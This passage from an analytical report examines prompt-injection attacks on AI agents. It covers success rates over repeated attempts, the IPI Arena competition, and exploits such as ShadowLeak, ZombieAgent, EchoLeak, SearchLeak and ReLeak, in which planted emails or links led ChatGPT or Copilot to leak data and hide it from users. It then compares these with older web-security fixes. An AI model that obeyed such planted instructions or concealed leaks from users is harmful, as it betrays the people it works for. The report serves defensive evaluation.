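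If the reported figures are accurate, the safeguards stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. PIGuard had a similar effect on adaptive attackers in outside researchers' tests. Both partial defenses made a real difference, but most of the attacks that would have succeeded without them still did.

### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

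1 − (1 − p)^k

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 that Narisetty and colleagues quote do not follow this formula. The table compares them with the formula and with a simple alternative. The alternative assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Same 4.7% chance everywhere | 63% of scenarios vulnerable | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
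| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |

The alternative fits almost perfectly. This does not prove that exactly 37% of scenarios were safe, because other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit too, and attempts that repeat the same idea would also flatten the curve. But the fit does count against the common reading, which Narisetty and colleagues share, that the probability of failure climbs toward certainty as attempts accumulate. The three figures are just as consistent with a curve that has already leveled off at 63%.

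If every task carried the same 4.7% risk, the only protection would be to limit the number of attempts. If the risk is concentrated in some tasks, a company can keep the agent away from those tasks or require approval for them, and use it freely for the rest. But the company must first identify the risky tasks, and an average across scenarios doesn't show which they are.

(Narisetty and colleagues attribute the figures to coding. They may instead come from Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark, for which Anthropic's results also run from one attempt to a hundred. The arithmetic is the same either way.)

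Measuring success over many attempts can also make a useful safeguard look ineffective. Suppose a safeguard stops nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, cutting the success rate per attempt from 17.8% to 1.8%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 of them still has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The 57.1% figure for Opus 4.6 with safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how well those safeguards work against an attacker who tries only once, and they may work much better in that case.

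A success rate per attempt doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is a share of attempts, there were 0.82 successes per scenario on average. Those successes could all be in fewer than 1% of scenarios, or they could be spread over as many as 82%. An attacker with one try would have the same average chance of success in both cases, but a persistent attacker would almost always fail in the first and usually succeed in the second.

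### A general attacker and a specialist

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a survival rate of 60% against a general adaptive attacker and 36% against one limited to a single technique. Damianakis and Psounis, who cite the report, add that the general attacker had 150 attempts and that the single technique was turn injection, in which planted text imitates the structure of a conversation.

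The general attacker presumably used most of its attempts on weaker ideas and stopped trying turn injection too soon. A scenario is safe only if both attackers fail, so at most 36% of scenarios were safe. A card with results from only the first test would have shown 60%.

The gap between static and adaptive tests therefore seems to be only part of the measurement problem. Google's general attacker was adaptive and had a generous budget, but its results still overstated the model's resistance by at least 24 percentage points. Opus 4.5 withstood a hundred attempts in 37% of scenarios, but that figure may also be too high, since a specialist attacker might have succeeded in some of them.

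A general attacker's score can also hide the benefit of a narrow fix. If Google trained the model only to resist turn injection, the specialist's success rate could fall sharply while the general attacker's barely changed, because the general attacker rarely used the technique. A developer who watched only the general score might then discard a fix for the technique the model resists least, which is the only kind of narrow fix that helps against an attacker who can choose techniques.

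### The same test for thirteen models

Developers' tests differ so much that readers can rarely compare products. A public competition, IPI Arena, came closer to a common test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use. Participants knew the agent's task and the exact action they had to make it take, but they controlled only one piece of outside content.

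To count as successful, an attack usually had to deceive the user as well. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A planted marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. In 34 of the scenarios, a language model judged whether the agent's reply had concealed the attack, and an attack that showed in the reply did not count.

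Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The organizers hid the models' names so participants could not single out a company they disliked, and most models attracted a similar number of attackers.

The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 is therefore 0.5%, 4.7% or 63.0%, depending on the test and the number of attempts. All three figures are legitimate. The competition's rate is the lowest partly because attackers had to conceal what they had done, and partly because it includes failed attempts by people who were still learning. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judgment. If the organizers had divided successes by submissions instead of attempts, the overall rate would have been 12.8%.

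For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded attack counted as another success, and the steady growth doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses. The organizers' analysis of transfer is more informative. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, which suggests that a fix specific to one task would leave the underlying weakness in many others.

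Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability in a single turn, since real attackers know less. That seems too strong, because the competition included only attacks its participants thought of, and the Gemini result shows how much a general search can miss.

### Who chooses the test

Companies want good numbers, and they choose what to test, how to count and which results to announce. Anthropic measured progress on its browser extension with an internal attacker that combines techniques "known to be effective", and compared the new version with the original release. Such a test can show improvement against known techniques, but not how the extension would do against an unfamiliar one or how it compares with a competitor's product.

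Tests also change between cards. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic dropped its measure of direct injection from the Opus 4.6 card because indirect injection is the greater threat to companies. The reason is sound, but the change makes comparisons over time harder. Coding results are also hard to compare, because attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 2.09% of the time against the later Opus 4.8, and it is unclear from the percentages alone whether the newer model was slightly weaker or the attacker had become stronger.

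Anthropic published the 78.6% in its cards even though the result was unflattering. Other developers had disclosed much less by early 2026. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without a breakdown by surface or number of attempts, and Google's card for Gemini 3, which Google called its "most secure model yet", described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates.

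A buyer who compared that phrase with a 78.6% success rate would probably choose Gemini. Yet in IPI Arena, which tested both companies' previous models on the same scenarios, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.5. The competition did not include the two newer models, so it does not settle which of those was safer. But it does show that the most candid developer can look the worst, which gives developers a reason to disclose less. Readers may be falsely reassured by a missing number as easily as by a misleading one.

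Outside testing helps, but it has limits. One of Anthropic's mid-2026 cards includes a live bug bounty alongside its own tests, which gives outsiders a reason to look for attacks the internal testing missed. Gray Swan is also a separate company, though AI developers sponsored its IPI Arena and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models to help improve them, and also built a benchmark from successful attacks. If a developer trains on the attacks it received and then reports its score on the benchmark, some of the improvement will come from familiarity. Nothing indicates that a developer has done this to inflate a score, but a buyer can't rule it out.

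### Attempts outside the tests

None of these rates includes the number of real attacks, which a company would need to estimate its losses. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their results as real-world frequencies. OWASP's incident records come closest to a public count, but they miss attacks that nobody noticed. For example, a manager who never hears about the contract deadline may blame a colleague or the post instead of suspecting an attack. The thousands of concealed successful attacks in IPI Arena suggest that this gap is serious.

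There is slightly better evidence about the kinds of attack that people try. Damianakis and Psounis cite an analysis that sorts techniques into six classes, of which the usual benchmarks for agent defenses cover only two to four. People facing a live defense used disguised text, social engineering and structural spoofing, the class that includes turn injection, far more than the benchmarks do. These people were not necessarily criminals, but unlike the writers of most benchmarks, they had a defense to beat. A developer whose tests follow the usual benchmarks may therefore be measuring resistance to a mix of attacks that determined attackers have abandoned.

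Developers could narrow this gap because their detectors run on real traffic. They could publish a monthly count of blocked injections, by surface and technique. The count would omit injections the detectors missed, but it would give buyers a minimum figure for attempted attacks. Without it, a manager who read the Opus 4.6 results could not tell whether the office was more likely to face an attacker who tries once, with a 17.8% chance of success before safeguards, or one prepared to try 200 times.

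## Reported attacks on products that had already been patched

Security researchers often publish a flaw once the developer has repaired it, so buyers can read about particular flaws even if they don't know how many attacks an assistant faces. When researchers break the same product again, their new report also provides evidence about the earlier repair. This has happened more than once with both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

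### ChatGPT's links

In 2025, three researchers at the security company Radware found that a single email could make ChatGPT leak private data. The weakness was in Deep Research, an agent that browses the web or the user's mailbox and writes a report on what it finds (The Record, *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). Text planted in the email led the agent to open a link to the attacker's site, with data from the mailbox added to the address. The user did not have to click anything, and because the request came from OpenAI's servers, an employer watching its own network would have seen nothing unusual.

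Radware called the flaw ShadowLeak and reported it on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on September 3, according to the timeline in Paganini's *ShadowLeak*.

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, says that OpenAI repaired the first flaw by restricting links: ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as it had received it, and refused to add anything to it even when told to. On September 26, 23 days after OpenAI had marked that flaw as resolved, Radware reported a variation that worked within this restriction. ChatGPT leaked private data to the attacker through its choice of which addresses to open, without altering any of them. OpenAI repaired the variation on December 16, 81 days after the report.

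Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a broader rule. ChatGPT may fetch an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Such an address is unlikely to contain the user's data. If the crawler has not found an address, the agent tries another site or warns the user. OpenAI had considered a list of trusted sites, but those sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people might learn to click through them.

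This rule may not have been the December fix. OpenAI's post does not mention ZombieAgent, and *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, dates the new link measures to around August 2025. OpenAI may already have had the broader check in some parts of ChatGPT before Radware's second report, but not in the part Radware attacked.

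### Was the first repair too narrow?

The August restriction was arguably justified as an emergency measure. It stopped the original attack, as even Radware acknowledges, and OpenAI had it in place about seven weeks after the report. The broader rule depends on a crawler and an index of the public web, which probably take longer to build and connect. If OpenAI had waited for them, the original attack would have kept working in the meantime.

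The problem predates August 2025. Embrace The Red's author reported this general kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added its first link check that December but left it out of some places, including the Mac and iPhone apps. The blog also described the idea behind the ZombieAgent variation in 2023, about two years before OpenAI wrote the August rule, so the gap in that rule is hard to excuse as unforeseeable. The rule was a reasonable stopgap but too narrow to be the final fix.

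OpenAI's fix was also narrow in an unusual way. It covered a broad range of entry channels and techniques, and it addressed the right exit route, but it blocked only one way of using that route. If the office manager had read that OpenAI had "fixed links", that would have been accurate about the attack Radware first reported, but not about links in general.

Radware found the same pattern in ChatGPT's memory, which stores information between conversations. OpenAI had tried to separate memory from connected apps, such as a mailbox, within a single chat, but the barrier worked in only one direction. A file that the user shared could leave instructions in memory that affected every later conversation. In a separate advisory, Radware called developers' guardrails "largely rule-based and reactive". That description fits these two restrictions well, though Radware sells protection for agents and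 so has a commercial reason to criticize existing guardrails.

OpenAI calls the broader link rule one layer among several. The company promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URL itself, not that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. Embrace The Red calls the rule "a significant improvement" that makes leaks harder but doesn't rule out small ones. OpenAI now applies the same mechanism to its Atlas browser and Deep Research, where it shows the user what the agent is about to send or blocks the request.

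In 2026, Check Point Research described another way for data to leak from ChatGPT, through the closed environment in which it runs code. ChatGPT was designed on the assumption that this environment could not send data out, so no warning appeared when it did. No rule about links, however well written, could have prevented this.

OpenAI's most recent measure, Lockdown Mode, places broader limits on outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. It reached personal accounts in June 2026. Willison (2026) welcomed it and quoted OpenAI's caveat that injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and affect its answers.

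### EchoLeak and three safeguards in a row

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs, with access to any mail and files its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider without the victim clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack got past three safeguards.

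The first defense was a detector for planted instructions, which missed an email written like ordinary business correspondence. The second was a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognized only one way of writing a link. The last was a browser rule that allowed images to load only from approved sites. One approved site belonged to Microsoft Teams, and a service there would fetch an outside address when asked, sending the data along with the request.

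The safeguards still made the attacker's work harder, because each one forced the researchers to find another weakness. If they had bypassed only the detector and the link filter, the attack would have needed the victim to click. Loading an image automatically removed the need for a click, but the browser rule blocked the request until the researchers found the Teams service.

But the attack also shows a limit of multiplying the layers' miss rates, which assumes that attacks are fixed in advance. The three safeguards here failed for unrelated reasons, which is close to what a designer would want. An attacker who can work on one safeguard at a time, though, can keep each bypass while looking for the next, so unrelated weaknesses are much more likely to delay such an attacker than to stop them.

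Microsoft began repairs in April 2025 and finished in May, before Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly let companies stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. The first change is a narrow mitigation, while the second covers much more but makes the assistant less useful.

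Customers had little official information to judge this by. Microsoft's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is a single sentence. In it, Microsoft says that an outsider could use the flaw to disclose information, but not which safeguard failed or what the repair covers. OpenAI's post about links is much more helpful because it names the one guarantee the rule is meant to give.

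### Copilot after EchoLeak

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so further cases were likely. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports that in October 2025 the researcher Adam Logue showed that a malicious spreadsheet could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak recent emails through its diagram feature. The victim had to click for that attack to work. The table compares EchoLeak with three later reports.

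| Flaw | Product | Repaired | How planted text got in | How data got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | May 2025 | Email | Image request through Teams |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | January 2026 | A link the victim clicked | Requests to the attacker's server |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | By mid-June 2026 | A link the victim clicked | Image request through Bing |
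| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | September to November 2026 | Email | Image request through Bing, a saved file link, or code |

The security company Varonis found Reprompt in the consumer version of Copilot and reported it on August 31, 2025. A link to Copilot could carry text that the assistant followed as if the user had typed it. When Microsoft released the fix in January, it said Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected, according to Particle News.

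Five months later, Varonis published SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which used the same entry point to attack the business version. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that the team was surprised to find it working there, given the extra protection that business products are supposed to have. Microsoft's January statement may have been true of the complete Reprompt attack, which chained several weaknesses, but it was a poor guide to whether the business version shared one of them. This does not show that any company relied on the statement.

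SearchLeak sent data out in much the same way as EchoLeak. Copilot's safeguard against dangerous output took effect only when the answer was complete, after the browser had begun to display it. A browser rule allowing images only from approved sites should then have stopped the leak, but Bing was approved and, like the Teams service in EchoLeak, would fetch an outside address on request. Taler stresses that all three weaknesses were necessary, so fixing any one would have broken the attack.

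This second recurrence is more damaging to Microsoft than the first. A repair to the model or its detector is bound to leave gaps, but a list of approved sites is ordinary software configuration, and someone can check every entry. Taler advises security teams to treat any approved site that fetches URLs on request as a possible way for data to leave. If Microsoft had applied that test to the whole list after EchoLeak, it might have identified the problem with Bing a year earlier.

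Sources differ on SearchLeak's severity. Taler says Microsoft rated it critical, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) says Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click. Both may be correct, since a developer can publish an overall rating alongside a numerical score.

Two reports from August 2026 concern repairs that Microsoft left incomplete for months. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, another Varonis discovery, reported in December 2025, which combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory. According to *Cybersecurity & Protection*, Microsoft quietly made a partial repair in February and completed it on August 18. Antipov (2026), in *Минус половина бюджета за клик*, reports a different delay, in which Microsoft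 had not fully repaired a Copilot flaw 144 days after learning of it.

Microsoft's February change left CoSnitch partly open for another six months. Microsoft had not announced the change, so it could hardly have persuaded customers that they were safe, and the case does not fit well with the criticism that narrow mitigations mislead.

### ReLeak

In the newest case, from December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026) presents in *ReLeak* three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click. All three began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while working on a legitimate request, and each sent the data out by a different route. One route went through Bing, as Nexo Causal notes in *ReLeak* (2026), although Microsoft had already repaired SearchLeak. That attack may have used a different Bing feature than SearchLeak did, in which case the earlier repair worked but was too narrow.

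*Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft closed the three routes on September 17, November 11 and November 15. As with the office assistant whose developer fixed one channel at a time, an attacker who knew all three routes could still get the data out until the last repair, 59 days after the first. Together, the repairs protected companies only against these three routes.

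AIAIAI.FYI adds that Microsoft documented a block on outbound traffic from the environment where Copilot runs code, but that the block failed. ChatGPT's code environment had failed in much the same way. Both were structural defenses, and a structural defense with an undiscovered gap may be especially misleading because other safeguards are designed around it.

The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Some evidence supports a more favorable view. None of the later attacks in the table reused EchoLeak's Teams service, which would have been the easiest choice for an attacker if it had still worked, so that fix seems to have held. The browser rule also still helps, because anyone who wants to leak data through an image must find an approved service that will forward the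 request. The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot reported in October 2025 and June 2026 required the victim to click, which EchoLeak had not, although ReLeak later worked without a click.

### Command filters in coding agents

Coding agents often run commands on the user's computer through a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. Many developers add a filter to block commands that look destructive. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI examined 11 popular open-source agents and found that attackers could get past the filters in 10 of them. Adversa AI named the flaw GuardFall.

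The filters compared the text of a command with known dangerous patterns. But a shell expands and rewrites parts of a command before running it, so a command that looks harmless to the filter can be destructive when it runs. Adversa AI found five classes of such commands. Some agents split a command into its parts before checking it, which worked better but still missed some classes.

GuardFall is not strictly prompt injection, because the weakness would exist even if a user typed the command by hand. It matters here because such a filter is meant to limit the damage after an injection succeeds. The filter is a structural defense, but like one that looks for suspicious phrases in an email, it failed because it checks the wording of an action rather than its effect, which is where the danger lies.

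Only one agent, Continue, blocked everything that Adversa AI tried. It evaluates each command with several components instead of one list of patterns. Its result is encouraging evidence for combining checks, but it has the same limits as any other static test, because the agents were compared on a fixed set of five attack classes and SC Media's account does not describe an attempt to design a sixth against Continue.

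According to SC Media, the research found that such filters offer a false sense of security. This finding supports the measurement claim well, but it doesn't show how much the agents' users trusted the filters.

### Other reports from July and August 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that the attacks on agents published by four research teams within about ten days in July share one underlying flaw, but at least one of them fits that description poorly. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a click to make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's mail, documents and calendar. The assistant started a built-in task without checking that a person had asked for it. The attack exploited a conventional software flaw and did not need planted text to persuade the model. Training the model to resist injection would not have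 helped, but checking that the click was real would have blocked this route completely.

The August report on Grok, xAI's assistant, describes a prompt injection attack. When a user asked for a summary, a web page could make Grok send the user's chats and other personal information to an attacker. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) says that Grok was still leaking data when the report appeared, although Adversa AI had raised the problem in June. The researchers think current guardrails miss the attack because they inspect incoming text only in the form it arrives in. But the case is mainly evidence of a slow response, because there was no fix yet for a second attack to bypass.

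### Reading case reports

The cases above can't provide a failure rate for narrow mitigations, because researchers usually write up a repair only when they have found a way past it. Suppose one developer repairs 50 flaws and 45 of the repairs hold, while another repairs six and only one holds. Outsiders would read five reports of failure about each. Counting such reports would make almost any actively studied product look impossible to secure.

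Repairs made inside a company are even harder to count. When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a weakness in Atlas, the public learns about it only if OpenAI chooses to describe it. This internal work may be the best evidence that repeated narrow fixes help, but most of it never becomes public.

The repeated findings are also partly due to researchers returning to products they have broken before. Varonis found Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, and Radware found both of the ChatGPT flaws. Faisal says the ReLeak team had also exposed the similar flaw a year earlier. People who have broken a product once know where to look next. All three companies also sell security products, so they gain from a striking result. An assistant with no such history may be safer than Copilot, or it may have had fewer capable people trying to break it.

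The harm is also uncertain. Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak before the repair, and the reports on Reprompt and ReLeak are similar. In all three cases, researchers found the flaw, told the developer and waited for the repair before publishing, as supporters of partial fixes want. The absence of known exploitation is weaker evidence when an attack leaves few traces for the victim, as ShadowLeak did. The developer can search its own servers' records, but outsiders can't verify what it reports.

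Estimating how often attacks recur after a repair requires a fair sample, but one working attack is still enough to show that a repair left a related route open. The route must have existed when the developer made the repair, because a feature added later can introduce a hole that the repair could not have covered.

By that standard, ZombieAgent is the strongest case, because ChatGPT could already open links and the idea behind the variation was already public. SearchLeak is nearly as strong, because it used an entry method known from Reprompt and sent data out through the same kind of approved service as EchoLeak, though Microsoft may have added Bing to the approved list later. ReLeak sent data out through saved files and code, which is weaker evidence against the earlier repairs because either route might depend on something Copilot could not do in May 2025.

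## How partial fixes fared against earlier software flaws

Developers have been repairing AI assistants for only a few years, but websites and ordinary programs for decades, long enough to see how partial fixes turned out. Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with three older flaws, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory errors, in which a program also confuses an attacker's data with instructions. They conclude that "detection lost and structure won", which describes SQL injection well but fits the other two less closely.

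### SQL injection

Many websites build database commands in a language called SQL by joining their own text to something a visitor typed. If the visitor types characters with a special meaning in SQL, the database may run part of the input as a command and let the visitor read or change everything it holds.

Programmers can filter the input for anything that looks like a command. They can also escape it, marking special characters so that the database reads them as ordinary text. Both methods depend on anticipating every dangerous input, and missing one leaves the site open to attack.

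With a parameterized query, the program gives the database a command with gaps for the visitor's data. The database works out the structure of the command before filling the gaps, so the data cannot become a command and the programmer no longer has to recognize an attack.

David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, though he gives no figures. He credits better defaults and approaches, but these came only after a decade of breaches, and even a complete fix protects only the sites that adopt it.

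### Magic quotes

PHP, a programming language behind many websites, used to escape input automatically. The feature, called magic quotes, added a backslash before quotation marks and similar characters in visitors' input before the site's own code ran. PHP Manual's *Why use Magic Quotes* (2006) presented it as protection for beginners and acknowledged that it made SQL injection less likely but still possible.

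Shiflett (2005), in *Magic Quotes*, objected to PHP escaping data when it arrives and argued that programs should escape it on output instead. Databases, web pages and emails each need different treatment, and PHP can't determine on arrival where the data will end up.

PHP's maintainers took about ten years to remove magic quotes. In a bug report from PHP (2002), one of them agreed that the feature was "a silly thing" but refused to drop it because too many people relied on it. By November 2005 the maintainers had changed their minds. According to *Minutes PHP Developers Meeting* (2006), they found magic quotes cumbersome because a program had no control over whether the setting was on. The PHP Manual's *Why not to use Magic Quotes* gives three reasons against the feature: portability, performance and inconvenience, such as stray backslashes in emails. These official reasons don't include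 the false assurance that the feature gave people.

The maintainers did use that argument against another feature at the same meeting. They decided to remove "safe mode", which restricted the files a program could open, partly because its name wrongly suggested that it made PHP safe. They kept open_basedir, a similar restriction with a more neutral name, because it was useful and caused little trouble, even though programmers could get around it too. In 2009, PHP developers worried that a proposed "tainted mode" would also create a false sense of security. They seem to have objected less to partial protection than to labels that overstated it.

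Convissor (2011), in *Request for Comments*, warned that some people relied on PHP's magic quotes without knowing it, so silently turning the feature off would open security holes in their sites. PHP removed it in version 5.4 anyway.

A writer at the SANS Internet Storm Center had called it "a valuable safety net", and a later edition of the PHP Manual acknowledged that it had helped a few beginners unknowingly write more secure code. People who didn't know about the protection can't have been falsely reassured by it. They may still have put off learning to write safe queries because nothing went wrong, but this history doesn't show how many did.

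### XSS Auditor

In cross-site scripting (XSS), a website displays text that an attacker supplied, and the visitor's browser runs part of it as a program. That program can do almost anything on the site that the visitor could.

In a reflected attack, the attacker's text reaches the page through the link the visitor opens. In a stored attack, the site has saved the text earlier, for example as a comment. In a DOM-based attack, the page's own code handles the text unsafely inside the browser.

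Google's Chrome browser included a filter called XSS Auditor from 2010. According to Chromium's *XSS Auditor*, the filter compared each page with the request that produced it and reacted if the same piece of code appeared in both. It covered only reflected attacks, and Chrome's developers did not treat ways around it as security bugs.

*A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering*, from 2014, reports that researchers got past Chrome's XSS filter on the first try in more than 80% of the vulnerable web applications they tested. All of these applications had DOM-based flaws, which Chrome's developers considered out of scope, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter did its intended job. It is better evidence of how much protection a site owner could safely assume from an "XSS" filter in the browser.

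Evidence from inside Google was more damaging. In 2018, the security engineer Eduardo Vela Nava said that his team had found a way past the filter for every internal XSS bug that had triggered it in three months (Security Boulevard, *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities*, 2019). The filter had reacted to each original attack but failed once an expert adapted the attack. PIGuard and MELON showed a milder version of this pattern.

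Vela Nava also said that the team had trouble persuading developers to fix bugs when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack. This directly supports the behavior claim, since a partial protection weakened the case for a proper repair. However, this is one engineer's account, and he did not say how many repairs developers delayed or skipped.

The filter also created new weaknesses. If it removed only the suspicious code, an attacker could make it disable one of the site's own scripts, including one that protected the site. If it blocked the whole page, an attacker could sometimes detect the block and use that to infer what the page contained. Chrome switched between the two responses. Braun argued in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* that the filter did more harm than good, and added that Google's security team had already proposed retiring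 it but Chrome's security team had dismissed the idea.

Chrome's developers decided to remove their filter the following summer. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave five reasons: there were many ways around the filter, it broke legitimate sites, it had no good way to respond to an attack it detected, it leaked information between sites, and the leaks were hard to fix. The list did not include developer complacency. Apple kept its version for two more years, until Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, said that the burden of maintaining it far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit".

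A supporter of partial fixes in general could still accept this decision. XSS Auditor failed as a layer of defense partly because it introduced vulnerabilities and other problems of its own. A layer without those problems might be worth keeping even if experts can bypass it.

### Content Security Policy

A Content Security Policy is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser, usually including a list of places the page may load scripts from. The browser enforces these rules no matter what an attacker inserts into the page, so the policy is much closer to a structural defense than to a filter that looks for suspicious text.

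Most Content Security Policies (CSPs) did not protect against cross-site scripting (XSS). In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched a Google index of about 100 billion pages and found 26,011 distinct policies across 1,680,867 hosts. They checked automatically whether an attacker who had found an XSS flaw in a site could run a script despite its policy.

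| Policies | Number | Share an attacker could get past |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Those in force and meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Those of the second group with no obviously unsafe setting | 2,437 | 51.05% |

Of the hosts with a policy, 99.34% got no protection against XSS. About a million of the hosts belonged to five e-commerce applications, so counting distinct policies instead of hosts gives a better idea of how often people wrote a policy that worked.

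Most failures occurred because the policies meant to restrict scripts still allowed those written directly into the page, which is where an attacker would put one. Of these policies, 87.63% had this exception. To remove it, many sites' developers would have had to rewrite large parts of their code.

The stricter policies failed because they allowed scripts from sites that attackers could exploit without controlling them. Of the 15 sites that policies most often approved as sources of scripts, 14 hosted something that an attacker could use to run their own code. EchoLeak got past Copilot's policy in a similar way nine years later. Repairing the worst sites would hardly have helped. Attackers could bypass 68% of all the policies using only the ten sites most useful to them. If those ten had removed their risky services, attackers could still have bypassed 66% using the remaining sites.

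Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed replacing the list of approved sites with a nonce, a new random value that the site generates for each page. The site attaches the nonce to its own scripts, and the browser runs only scripts that carry it. An attacker who inserts a script can't guess the value, so the browser blocks the script regardless of how many services the approved sites offer.

Google added a stricter rule called Trusted Types, which stops a page's code from passing ordinary text to functions that could run it. The text must first go through a small piece of code that developers can review closely. Google estimated that this could prevent at least 61% of the DOM-based flaws that its automatic code checks had missed. After moving 130 services to Trusted Types, Google reported "zero DOM XSS" in the migrated applications, according to PortSwigger's *Google checks rise of DOM XSS with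 Trusted Types*.

Report URI's *Google chose CSP* reports that XSS fell from 30% of Google's payments to outside bug finders in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, and that all the remaining reports concerned services Google had not yet migrated. Weichselbaum's Google slides, *Modern security features for web apps*, put the 2018 share at 35.6%, which would make the fall slightly larger. Report URI sells CSP monitoring, and XSS's share of payments would also fall if payouts for other bugs rose. Google was changing its development tools as well, so CSP probably doesn't account for the whole drop. Still, a drop of more than 85%, with no reports from the migrated services, is much stronger evidence than there ever was for XSS Auditor.

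Other sites have been slow to follow. In 2016, fewer than 1% of script rules included a nonce. By 2025, about 20% of sites with script rules used one, according to HTTP Archive, but 92% still listed the exception for scripts written into the page. Browsers ignore the exception when a nonce is present, but at least 72% of the sites had the exception and no nonce. A company with such a site can truthfully tell customers that it has a Content Security Policy and remain open to the main attack the policy was designed to stop.

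### Memory errors

Programs in languages such as C store data close to the information that determines what the program does next. If a program copies in more data than it reserved room for, the excess can overwrite that information and let an attacker take control.

Non-executable memory prevents the processor from running anything stored in an area meant for data, so attackers could no longer send their own code and run it there. They responded by linking together pieces of code already in the program. Address randomization made this harder by placing those pieces at unpredictable locations each time the program starts.

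Suppose an attacker has to guess among 65,536 possible locations. The chance of guessing correctly the first time is one in 65,536, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. If the program restarts at the same location each time, the attacker can try the locations one by one and will need about 33,000 guesses on average, with a crash after nearly every one. If a second flaw reveals the location, one attempt is enough.

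Attackers learned to bypass both measures, but a reliable attack now often needs either two flaws instead of one or a series of crashes that a defender may notice. David C hopes for a similar benefit in AI systems. He expects attackers to need several tries, so he recommends logging failed tool calls, which could expose an attack early.

Security engineers widely credit non-executable memory and address randomization with making attacks harder. The reasoning is convincing, but it is difficult to tell from attack counts how much they helped, because testing, programming tools and software updates improved over the same period.

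These measures avoid several problems that made XSS Auditor fail. An operating system can apply them to many programs at once, whichever flaw the attacker has found and however the data comes in. They don't depend on recognizing malicious data, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising it. They also don't indicate to developers that a particular bug is harmless.

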